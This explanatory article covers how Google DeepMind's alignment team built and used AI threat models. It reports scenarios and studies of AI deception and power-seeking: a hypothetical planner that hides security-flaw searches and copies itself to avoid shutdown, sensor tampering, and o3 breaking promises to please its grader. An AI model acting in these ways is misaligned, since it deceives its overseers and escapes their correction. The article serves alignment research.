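# How Google DeepMind's alignment team used threat models to choose its research, 2022 to 2025

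## What a threat model is and why the team started from one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, including systems far more capable than current ones. Google DeepMind (DeepMind until 2023), the Google subsidiary that develops the Gemini models, has a team for this work. Between 2022 and 2025, members of the team published a series of documents describing how AI might cause a catastrophe, then chose their research by asking what would prevent it. Such a description is called a threat model, a term also used in computer security for the attacks that a defender plans for.

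A threat model helps alignment researchers decide which projects get people and money this year, even though the catastrophe they worry about has never happened and they can't study it the way aircraft safety engineers study crashes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an "evidence dilemma", in which researchers must prepare defenses before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those defenses necessary. Waiting for that evidence is a poor option when the harm could be large enough to damage humanity as a whole, because the harm itself could be the first clear evidence.

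### Development models and risk models

In February 2021, soon after joining DeepMind, Rohin Shah, who now heads the team, proposed a way to choose research. He was speaking at an online meetup for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. The talk's abstract, printed in *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), describes a threat model as roughly a story of how today's world gets to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or something about as final. Once researchers have a good story, they can judge a piece of work by how much it reduces the chance of the story coming true.

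The slides of the same title as the talk, Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divide the story in two. A development model covers how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for Shah's purposes is any powerful AI system, with the level of power left vague on purpose. A risk model covers how that AGI then leads to catastrophe. Shah makes four claims about the pair:

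1. Solutions will not apply to real systems without a development model.
2. A risk model is important for finding solutions at all.
3. Both models should use the same notion of AGI.
4. The field did not yet have compelling examples of these models.

Two incomplete threat models show why Shah wanted both halves. The first is the "utility maximizer", an AI that always picks the plan scoring highest on some fixed measure of value. The risk is easy to describe: most such plans go better with more power, more resources and no off switch. It is also easy to think of remedies, such as milder forms of optimization or having the AI learn its goal from human behavior. But on his slide, Shah gives only a shrug for how likely AGI is to be a utility maximizer, because nobody has said how one would be built.

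Shah thought AGI could plausibly come from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn reward, or from language models, which learn to predict missing words. But that doesn't explain what would go wrong, and without an explanation researchers can't tell which solution would help. The third claim is that they can't just assume the risk from the first story applies to these technologies. Someone would have to argue that a network trained to predict words becomes the kind of system that grabs resources.

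Shah's own candidate was "bad generalization". Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, in his example because of a pandemic. The AI system uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have large effects, but it no longer does what people want. Because this story has both halves, it suggests a list of projects: train on the right objective, look inside the network to check that it learned the right concept, search for cases where it generalizes badly, choose data and architectures that generalize better, and make the system fall back on a safe default in unfamiliar situations. Shah called the development half debatable but more likely than not. He kept the fourth claim among his closing takeaways, so he evidently did not think his own example had filled the gap.

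Shah states on the first slide that the presentation gives his personal views and not DeepMind's. He was still cautious in December 2025, when he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he knew of no especially compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, only suggestive arguments that they could. He thought those arguments were enough to justify a large effort at prevention. A team can use this kind of threat model to plan its work without expecting the threat to come true.

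### How an AI system could come to work against its developers

Most of the team's threat models involve the way developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a system's answers, and developers use those judgments to adjust the system, usually through a second model that has learned to predict them. The system learns to produce answers that people rate highly, which may or may not be good for them.

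Specification gaming happens when the reward or the training data is flawed and the AI does what the training rewarded. Nanda (2021), in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, gives the example of developers who want human prosperity and tell an AI to raise GDP. GDP is easy to measure and tracks prosperity fairly well, but it stops doing so when something optimizes very hard for GDP alone.

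Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, and a better reward does not necessarily fix it. In new situations, the AI competently pursues an unintended goal that was consistent with everything in its training. Nanda compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who reproduced, and drives for food, status and pleasure led to reproduction well enough at the time. People today have the same drives and are just as competent, but their surroundings have changed and they use birth control, so following those drives no longer leads as reliably to reproduction. A developer could check every reward given in training, find no error, and still end up with such a system.

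Either failure could leave an AI with a goal that nobody intended. In most of the stories, this would become catastrophic because the AI seeks power. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the usual reason it would do so, which is that power gives a system more options, and more options help with almost any objective. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to run for mayor both start by raising money, even if neither values money for its own sake. Similarly, an AI with an unintended goal might gather resources and resist shutdown because both help it achieve that goal. Researchers call this misaligned power-seeking.

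Deceptive alignment explains why developers might not notice in time. An AI with an unintended long-term goal behaves well under evaluation so that it can pursue the goal later, as a dishonest employee might work diligently until given access to the company's money. The AI would need to understand that people are testing it and could retrain it. This possibility matters for choosing research because an honest system and a deceptive one can produce the same test results, so more testing of the same kind would not tell them apart.

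### What should steer alignment research?

None of this settles whether a story is the right place to begin. Researchers have given two main answers.

Under the threat-model approach, a method is worth pursuing if it blocks a specific path to catastrophe. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, defended specifying such paths in an October 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024). She said that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about extreme risks were talking past each other, and called it "imperative" to be as clear as possible about the technical paths that might produce harmful agents. Kenton and colleagues had applied a similarly practical standard in 2022, assessing the strengths and weaknesses of published threat models by how well each helped to generate and rank research projects. They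 warned readers not to treat the results as verdicts on the work overall.

The other argument on this side is about time. Shah, Irpan and colleagues agree that some approaches could give more general, theoretical guarantees, but they doubt these approaches will be ready soon enough, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore accept rougher empirical methods that can be ready sooner.

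The general-understanding answer is that people know too little about AI systems to name the path to harm, so basic science has to come first. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) is an early statement of this view from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the problem long before the large AI companies did. Nate Soares called the institute's aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He admitted that he could not explain "optimization" or "aiming" an AI at a task without great care. He also could not say what would count as "reasoning about the real world", though some dangers seem to arise only once a system does it. "We are currently confused about how to precisely name the alignment problem", he wrote, and he pointed to his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy of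 people trying to land on the Moon before anyone has worked out Newtonian mechanics. If he was right, threat models depend on terms that nobody can yet define, and a project that blocks the path to harm described in a threat model may not prevent any harm in practice.

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argues that people do not understand neural networks well enough to say much that is meaningful about how they function. He favors research that explains how systems work over engineering that merely gets them to work, and within that research he favors studying a network's internal cognition over studying its behavior. He also objects that researchers disagree deeply about which threat models are likely, and therefore about which of a project's effects are good, which is a problem for the threat-model test. *Position: "AI Alignment" Encompasses Competing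 Technical Priorities* (2026) adds that a measure that promotes alignment under one conception can be counterproductive under another, partly because the people involved start from different threat models.

That is a serious problem for a field that wants a common standard, but less so for a single team, which can discuss the candidates and choose one. The team may still choose the wrong one, and any story about the future concrete enough to be useful is almost certain to be wrong in some respect.

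A harder disagreement is over whether anyone can predict how understanding will be useful. Ngo argued in late 2025 that this is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs, and asked his readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of a theory they had not yet invented. He was commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, explained why they had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer a network and turned to problems with measurable results. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another commenter responded to the argument for curiosity by asking whether scientists' curiosity had not also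 driven much of the progress that created the danger.

The team has tried basic science itself, in a study of "grokking", in which a network that has long since mastered its training examples suddenly becomes good at new ones. The researchers found an explanation and used it to predict several new effects correctly. According to Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, they had hoped that understanding training better would also make AI safer, but this mostly didn't happen. The team stopped investing in the "science of deep learning", though it said it would love to see others do more. One study is weak evidence against basic science, particularly if Ngo is right that the benefits come late and in unexpected ways, but the decision does show that the team leans away from such work when it has to choose.

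In daily work the two camps overlap more than the argument suggests, because a researcher could do the same work while holding either view. Nanda, who sorted alignment research by its motives before he joined Google DeepMind, put interpretability under "robustly good approaches", work that looks useful in many scenarios without depending on any particular one. In his slides, Shah argues for interpretability from one specific story about bad generalization. The difference shows when money is short, or when a project has taught people a lot about networks without visibly improving safety.

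### The team and its documents

The team now goes by the name AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe it as the company's principal group for technical work aimed squarely at existential risk from AI. In 2024 it had somewhere between 30 and 50 people, depending on where one draws its boundaries, according to a reply under the forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Three sets of documents carry the strategy, and they do not all have the same authority:

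- **November 2022:** Team members reviewed ten threat models, nine already published and one by Shah that first appeared in the review, and described the scenario they thought most likely, given a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The posts belong to a collection, Vika (2022), *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, that offers the team's "understanding of and opinions on" the subject. Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, a researcher on the team.
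- **March 2023:** Krakovna and Shah shared slides on the research plan that followed from the scenario. These gave the alignment team's views as a work in progress, without official endorsement from DeepMind.
- **April 2025:** Shah, Irpan and 28 co-authors, among them the company's co-founder Shane Legg, published a company paper that sorts risks into four areas by the mitigation each needs. Google DeepMind (2025) presented it on the company's own website on 2 April.

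The first two therefore record what a group of researchers believed, not company policy. The 2025 paper has the company's name on it, but it describes its approach as exploratory and likely to change. Shah and Farquhar still recommended it in July 2026 as the best account of the team's overall vision.

"Threat-model-first" is an outside description of this strategy rather than the team's own slogan, but it fits reasonably well. In 2024, between the second document and the third, the team conceded that its largest research bets did not necessarily add up to a systematic approach to risk. Its remedy was to map how misalignment could lead to harm and to base its priorities on that map.

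## Surveying published threat models and choosing one

The team first surveyed published threat models in two posts on 1 November 2022, both by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes ten threat models and lists strengths and weaknesses for each. *Clarifying AI X-risk* sorts the ten and describes the scenario the group found most likely.

### Judging a story by the research it suggests

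A story can be true and still fail the group's test of usefulness for research, if nobody can think of an experiment to run after reading it. That was roughly the complaint about the one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who breaks the case for AI catastrophe into six claims, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand what power over people would gain them.
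2. People have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each claim a probability and multiplies them to get about 5% by 2070. He would add a couple of percentage points for catastrophes that break his assumptions. The reviewers liked the structure because a reader who disagrees with the 5% can point to the claim they dispute. But Carlsmith doesn't give a development model. He puts the first claim at 65% without much detail on how it would come true, and the reviewers found it hard to derive concrete research questions from systems of unknown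 design.

Ajeya Cotra's story includes a development model, and she states her assumptions openly. She assumes that AI companies race to train powerful models, that they take only basic precautions against a takeover, and that pretraining followed by human feedback on many tasks is enough to produce a model that can do science. One company trains such a model, which Cotra calls Alex. It becomes a creative planner with long-term goals, realizes that it is a machine learning model, and works out how its developers trained it and how its evaluators think. From then on, it can score best by looking aligned, deceiving its evaluators if necessary. Later, many copies of Alex automate research, and human control weakens. Alex then gains by seizing power, whether it wants reward itself or something else.

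Cotra considers several ways researchers could prevent this scenario. She doubts that better human feedback or more varied training would help much, but thinks it might help to use interpretability to select for good motives, or to supervise how a model works and not only its results. The reviewers complained mainly that her post was too long and included some unnecessary detail. They suspected that even the training recipe wasn't essential to her argument, since anything that produces a competent, creative planner would produce a similar threat. Of the published threat models, Cotra's is the closest to the one the group chose.

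Shah, who was also one of the reviewers, removed nearly every detail of training from his own story. He imagines developers who start with a random neural network, change its parameters slightly at random, keep the change if the network does better at some difficult task, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Nobody would train an AI so wastefully. Shah's claim is that whatever method does produce AGI will also be a search through possible programs, with similar safety properties. He expects such a search to find a program that approximates consequentialist reasoning, meaning that it predicts the outcomes of many plans and carries out the one that scores best on some metric. Suppose the metric is the number of paperclips, and the program considers three plans:

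- **Print "xpiqn" forever.** This produces no extra paperclips.
- **Order a million paperclips with the developers' money.** This produces about a million, after which the developers notice and turn the system off.
- **Do whatever people want while secretly searching for security flaws.** Once it finds a good one, the system copies itself to other data centers, makes sure that nobody can turn it off, and only then makes paperclips. The number is astronomical.

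The program picks the third plan without any hostility toward people. It would do the same with any metric that people don't share and that rises steeply with more resources. The reviewers objected that the third plan is much more complicated than the other two, so a program is less likely to generate it. They added, however, that many dangerous plans are short. They also wanted more argument that training would produce this kind of planner. Shah leaves out how training works, which makes it hard to judge how likely the story is with current technology.

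Michael Cohen thought the reviewers had marked his paper down for a similar lack of detail. In the paper, an AI earns reward for keeping a room at a set temperature, but it sees only the reading on a sensor. Its reward could depend on the room's temperature or on the sensor reading. A sufficiently advanced AI would run experiments to find out, learn that only the reading counts, and tamper with the sensor. It would then have reason to protect its control of the reward, using energy and resources that people need to survive.

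The reviewers wrote that Cohen and his co-authors say little about how AGI will be built and exclude supervised learning, in which a system learns to imitate examples. Cohen replied that the exclusion hardly matters if supervised learning is unlikely to threaten anyone's existence. He considered it a strength that his argument holds for any learning algorithm, because nobody knows what future algorithms will look like. Kenton agreed, but said this generality was also a weakness because it makes it harder to use the argument to generate and prioritize research projects. He then promised the note at the top of the review that limits its verdicts to that use. Cohen's defense is a good one for deciding whether to worry about AI, but Kenton had to decide what the team should work on.

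### Sorting the ten by cause and path

The group sorted the threat models by the technical cause of the AI's bad behavior and by the path to catastrophe. The cause is specification gaming if developers gave bad feedback on the actual training data. Feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose, whatever the motives of the AI being trained. Rewarding a scheming AI for a good answer is therefore still good feedback. Goal misgeneralization shows up on inputs that the AI did not see in training.

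The group admitted that under this rule, one bad rating among a huge number makes a failure count as specification gaming, even though that rating probably made no difference. Developers who collect millions of ratings will always get some wrong, so someone applying the rule strictly could classify almost any real failure as specification gaming.

The path to catastrophe is either misaligned power-seeking or the interaction of many AI systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. Paul Christiano described one story of each kind. In his power-seeking story, training favors systems that seek influence, because a weak system gains influence by pleasing its overseers. In his interaction story, AI systems become so good at pursuing easily measured goals that human values gradually stop shaping society. Andrew Critch describes companies that automate one job after another under competitive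 pressure until they use up the farmland and drinking water that people need.

The other three authors focus on what happens inside a single system. Ngo describes a neural network that learns, over three phases of training, to pursue goals, then to deceive its supervisors, then to seek power beyond their control. Nate Soares expects a system's capabilities to generalize further than its alignment, so that alignment techniques stop working just as the system becomes dangerous. Evan Hubinger argues that training is more likely to produce a deceptive model than an aligned one, partly because a simple long-term goal is easier to encode than the goal the developers intended.

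| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen | Carlsmith, Christiano (influence), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of multiple systems | Critch, Christiano (measured goals) | Empty | Empty |

No threat model in the sample described how goal misgeneralization could lead to catastrophe through many interacting systems. The group said it would like to see such threat models and had not analyzed this path much itself. Five of the threat models fell in the same cell, which the group took as a sign that alignment researchers agree more than their disagreements suggest. That is probably true, but the five are not independent pieces of evidence, because the group had picked the most popular writings in which the main risk is technical, and it thought Cotra's post might already cover everything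 in Ngo's.

The columns are less certain than the rows. In *Cheat Sheet of AI X-Risk*, a 2023 guide to the same literature, an intern at the French organization EffiSciences called the group's treatment of technical causes "inadequate" and argued that Cohen's scenario looks more like goal misgeneralization. Cohen had said something similar in his exchange with Kenton, where he called the question of room or sensor "fundamentally about goal (mis)generalization". The group's own rule doesn't clearly settle the matter, because the answer depends on when the tampering began. If the sensor was accurate throughout training, all the feedback was good, and an AI that tampers with the sensor later has misgeneralized. If the AI already tampered during training and earned reward for it, the feedback was bad. The difference matters for choosing projects because better feedback helps only in the second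 case.

### The consensus threat model

The group then looked for a threat model its members could agree on. It asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, assuming it does cause one. The answer doesn't depend on how likely the catastrophe is, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could accept the same answer.

The development model has two lines:

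- Developers scale up deep learning. They pretrain a large general-purpose model and fine-tune it with RLHF.
- AGI does not need many more fundamental innovations.

The risk model is longer:

- The risk comes from a mix of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, with a bit more from goal misgeneralization.
- A misaligned consequentialist arises and seeks power. This is a system that compares plans by their outcomes, as in the paperclip example, on a metric that its designers did not intend. It perhaps arises mainly during RLHF, because the tasks there benefit more from planning than predicting text does.
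- Developers don't catch it, because a power-seeking system has reason to be deceptively aligned. A scratchpad for memory and planning might speed this up.
- Important people don't understand the problem, and society responds inadequately to the warning signs. It may also be unclear who actually controls AI development.
- Interpretability is hard.

Members agreed on some of these lines and differed on others. They tried to include enough detail to be useful, but not so much that the story would probably be wrong. The team made interpretability one of its research bets despite the last line.

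### Does the story need deliberate deception?

In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said he was surprised that people thought the most probable failure was an AI deceiving its operators to gain power. In RLHF, people already reward answers that mislead them, so training selects for deception even if the system has no plan. Wentworth found Christiano's story about measured goals much more plausible as a default. That story also ends in disaster but needs fewer assumptions, which he thought made it more probable.

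Another commenter asked why deception alone would be so dangerous, since a chatbot that misleads everyone it talks to is not working toward anything. Wentworth answered that companies will let AI run large parts of the economy because it pays, and that AI systems that mislead people in profitable ways will then tend to win out, as profitable companies do.

Shah, speaking only for himself, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone find a solution. He wanted any added detail to cover much of the probability of doom and to give researchers a way to work on the problem, and he thought deception did both.

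He guessed "maybe 20:1" odds that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. He argued that while people can still turn an AI off, an AI that never thinks about deceiving them will ask for their help with its bad plans, and they will stop it. He expected AI systems that can think about deception to come well before systems powerful enough to ignore people. Deception also gives researchers something to work on, because a deceptive AI in some sense knows that its designers don't want what it is doing. Researchers can try to extract that knowledge, which seems more manageable than teaching an AI all of human values. The team's 2025 paper later included this kind of knowledge in its definition of misalignment.

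At odds of 20:1, explicit deception accounts for about 95% of the risk from misalignment, so a team that eliminated it would leave about 5%. Wentworth gave no odds, but if they are close to 1:1, a team that concentrates on deception is neglecting about half of the risk.

The 95% figure also assumes that a future saved from deception won't go wrong in another way. Suppose that 21 of every 100 possible futures end in a misalignment catastrophe, 20 of them through explicit deception. If researchers solve deception but a quarter of those 20 futures still fail for another reason, six catastrophes remain instead of one. Shah anticipated this objection. He thought such a second failure fairly unlikely, but named it as the main point on which someone could change his mind.

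The two ended up closer than they started. Wentworth said that he would want to be very sure the deception story was false before building AGI, and that he too expected advanced AI to become consequentialist. But he thought RLHF could lead an AI to deceive others by first deceiving itself, much as people often do. Researchers who searched its internals for thoughts about fooling humans might then find none.

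Shah found this plausible and considered dropping the phrase "explicitly thinking about it". He would require only that the system at some point compute a reason to prefer the deceptive action. Wentworth basically agreed, but noted that a good rule of thumb can exclude the honest action before the system computes anything about it. He also accepted that such deception is detectable in principle, but doubted that current work was on track to detect it. Shah's looser definition makes 20:1 easier to believe because it covers more kinds of deception. It also weakens the research approach, because the knowledge that researchers hope to extract may be much harder to recognize.

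Krakovna later reviewed the post and still endorsed the categories and the consensus threat model. She remained uncertain about deceptive alignment, which is the threat model's explanation for why developers don't catch the AI in time. In particular, she was unsure whether large language models would become goal-directed enough for it.

### Evidence from later training runs

By 2026, researchers could test part of that step on real models. Developers had added large amounts of reinforcement learning in which an automated grader scores the model's work, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's o3 at four points in such a run, without safety training. They asked whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed the grader would reward.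 Both usually lead to the same behavior, so the researchers gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader would reward.

They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Another copy got documents with the roles reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. These are the rates at which they broke it:

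| Point in o3's training | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. It broke promises by default and mostly stopped when it believed the grader valued honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% rate could easily mistake it for an honest model.

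The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, while its choices among those three changed much less. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, such a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The difference was smaller for another open model, Kimi K2.5, where the version trained to cheat shifted by 15 points and the original by 2.

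These results make the deception step more believable but do not confirm it. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. Deceptive alignment in the consensus threat model is the second kind, while Cotra's story allows for either.

The experiment partly supports both Wentworth and Shah. Ordinary training pressure seems to be enough to produce deception, as Wentworth argued, and the experiment gives no sign that the model wanted power. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an example, the model called its own plan "explicit deception" and then carried it out. Shah hoped to extract this kind of knowledge. But reading what a model writes would not always be enough. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30%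 to 32% of transcripts and acted to please them in 39% to 42%.

Other researchers have asked why training would spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change in a population under selection. The researchers trained a very simple artificial system with a reward that ignored a certain trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with good actions, and less common when the correlation was negative. A tendency to please a grader could spread in the same way.

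*Physics of RL* adds the hypothesis, based on a toy model, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in nearly every environment, while a specific habit earns it in only a few. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward prevails if training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test arguments like the one about diversity. If more diverse training does favor reward-seeking, then the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, training on a wider range of situations, would make reward-seeking more likely.

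The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The study was a course project on one model. Olmo 3 probably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3, so the effect might appear only with more training. It could also depend on something particular to OpenAI's training run, which outsiders can't inspect.

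## Turning the threat model into a research plan

In their March 2023 slides, Krakovna and Shah picture training as a path through a space of possible AI models. Red regions contain highly capable models that cause catastrophic harm, and blue regions contain equally capable but aligned models. They expect training to end in a red region by default. They plan to find a point where the path goes wrong, for example where training rewarded deception, and apply an alignment technique there to steer training toward a blue region.

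A commenter asked what would stop a blue model from turning red later, if it is as capable and self-aware as the slides suggest. The team answered that an aligned model would have an incentive to preserve its goals, but would need people's help to generalize them correctly.

### Components and enablers

The team divided its research into components, which build parts of an aligned model, and enablers, which make the components easier to get right, mostly by detecting dangerous properties. The table matches this work to the steps of the consensus threat model. Krakovna and Shah did not rate their own coverage, so the last column is a judgment based on the projects they listed.

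| Step in the threat model | Work that addresses it | Cover in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Scalable oversight, later renamed amplified oversight; process-based feedback, which rewards a system's steps as well as its results | Strong |
| Goal misgeneralization | "Mitigating goal misgeneralization"; red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures | Weak |
| A misaligned planner seeks power | Detecting goal-directedness, partly with causal theory | Weak |
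| Deceptive alignment hides the problem | Interpretability; cross-examination, which checks answers for consistency | Large investment, unproven methods |
| Developers don't notice that a model has become dangerous | Capability evaluations; predicting sudden jumps in ability | Moderate |
| Society responds inadequately | Outreach inside the company and to institutions | Mostly left to a governance team |

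One commenter liked the plan but said that "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounds like a problem statement rather than research. The criticism is fair, and the gap matters because the group considered goal misgeneralization a slightly larger source of risk than specification gaming. The slides may make the gap look worse than it was. Krakovna later retitled the post because some readers had assumed it covered all of the team's thinking.

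OpenAI's plan at the time had similar components, since both companies were building on RLHF. The DeepMind team was less confident that the components would work by default, so it relied more on interpretability and capability evaluations. OpenAI also planned to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, while the DeepMind team mostly expected other people to build such systems. In the 2025 company paper, Shah and colleagues still describe automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its main aim.

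### Five hopes and what would show them false

Krakovna and Shah based the plan on five "general hopes". Some are much easier to test than others:

1. **The most harmful outcomes happen when the AI "knows" it is doing something people don't want.** A catastrophe in which nothing inside the system represented that conflict would count against this. The self-deceiving AI that Wentworth described comes close.
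2. **The techniques don't have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence.** They only have to work earlier, while training could still go either way. This would be false if a model could become able to defeat the techniques between one round of checks and the next.
3. **The game is "skewed in our favour".** Developers can restart training, choose all the data, and use interpretability to examine and change a model's beliefs and goals. Evidence against this would be models that keep their bad goals despite such changes, or learn to hide them.
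4. **Interpretability is hard but not impossible.** Almost nothing could show this false. Whether it will be ready in time is a more useful question.
5. **Researchers can train models against their own alignment techniques.** They learn whether the models deceive the techniques, and can show any bad behavior to decision-makers. This would fail if deception that researchers train into a model looked unlike deception that arises by itself, or if decision-makers ignored the demonstrations.

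A critic worried that the team was using these hopes as assumptions. Shah, speaking for himself, replied that most of them were clearly true and should make people more hopeful. He acknowledged that interpretability might be well beyond what people can do in the time available. That makes the fourth hope easy to defend but not very useful, because the plan depends on interpretability working before dangerous systems arrive.

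Shah considered the second hope a claim about how the research would help. He thought training is less likely to reach a red region if developers catch more early examples of deception. He asked for counterarguments that don't assume a superintelligence is already there to outwit the technique.

Another commenter questioned the third hope, saying that a misaligned model needs to win only once. Shah thought this changed the odds somewhat, but not very much, because people also need to win only once, if winning means building an aligned AI that ends the period of acute danger. He didn't expect either side to win in this way while humans were still doing a meaningful part of alignment work. He expected many AI systems that could take over together but not individually.

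Shah's answer makes one undetected failure less alarming, but the systems could still share a flaw. If a company runs thousands of copies of one model, a mistake in its training affects every copy.

### Which pessimistic claims the team accepted

Yudkowsky had published a list of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to end in disaster. In August 2022, eight members of the team gave their opinions on each of them in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They largely agreed with several of the most worrying claims:

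- An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over.
- Abilities that an AI develops for tasks people want will carry over to tasks they don't want.
- Training on a simple and exact objective does not ensure that the AI adopts that objective.
- Some problems appear only in dangerous situations.
- Accepting correction from people conflicts with choosing actions by their consequences.

Members of the alignment team disagreed most with the claim that a few people must perform a "pivotal act", a drastic move that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. They agreed that the period of acute risk has to end, but thought cooperation or regulation could end it. They also disagreed that building systems that accept correction is an unsolvable problem, and thought the world could survive without the kind of plan Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind. They were divided on whether the world could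 cooperate to avoid building AGI, and on whether capabilities generalize further than alignment.

These answers help explain why the team put so much work into enablers. Yudkowsky argued that people who discover that a model is planning to kill them still won't know how to build one that isn't. Most of the team members who commented agreed, but one thought that such a discovery would "massively" change the debate about AI risk. Another hoped that overseers using interpretability would prevent such a model from arising.

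The survey probably makes the team look more pessimistic than it was. Members often agreed with an argument as worded but not with how much risk it implied, and the survey had only one rating for both.

### The bets by August 2024

By August 2024, the team had three large bets: amplified oversight, interpretability, and frontier safety, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities. In a summary that month, Shah and colleagues conceded that these bets did not necessarily add up to a systematic approach. They wrote that even perfect oversight might not be enough, because an AI in an unfamiliar situation could do things its overseers would never endorse. To address this, they wanted to invest in adversarial training, uncertainty estimation and monitoring.

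Goal misgeneralization was missing, and the 2023 plan had also covered it only thinly. The team had studied it but had not made it one of the three bets. Using a threat model to identify such a gap doesn't make it easier to fill. Researchers had concrete methods to try for oversight and interpretability, and those areas got the investment.

The other two bets had problems too. Frontier safety had so far focused mainly on people misusing AI, although the 2023 slides presented capability evaluations as part of a plan against misalignment. In amplified oversight, the team tested debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate did significantly worse than giving the judge the information, although theory suggested it should do about as well. When everyone had the same information, weak judges did no better with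 a debate than without one. The debaters' arguments seemed quite good, so the researchers attributed these results to the judges and started training better ones.

### Testing the interpretability bet

The interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE expresses the numbers inside a network at one moment as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would stand for a concept people could understand. If so, they might be able to look up which concepts a model was using, including deception.

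In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even when a prompt included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples of a network's internal activity.

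The researchers trained both methods on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers expected the SAE to do better on the new prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less easily misled by accidental patterns. The opposite happened:

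| Method | Training prompts | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Perfect (1.0) | Nearly perfect (about 0.999) |
| One SAE dictionary entry | Could not fit them | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE dictionary entries | Could fit them | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the network's activity than on the original activity, so the SAE was probably losing relevant information.

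SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best dictionary entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this before the comparison, which probably also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could also detect such patterns.

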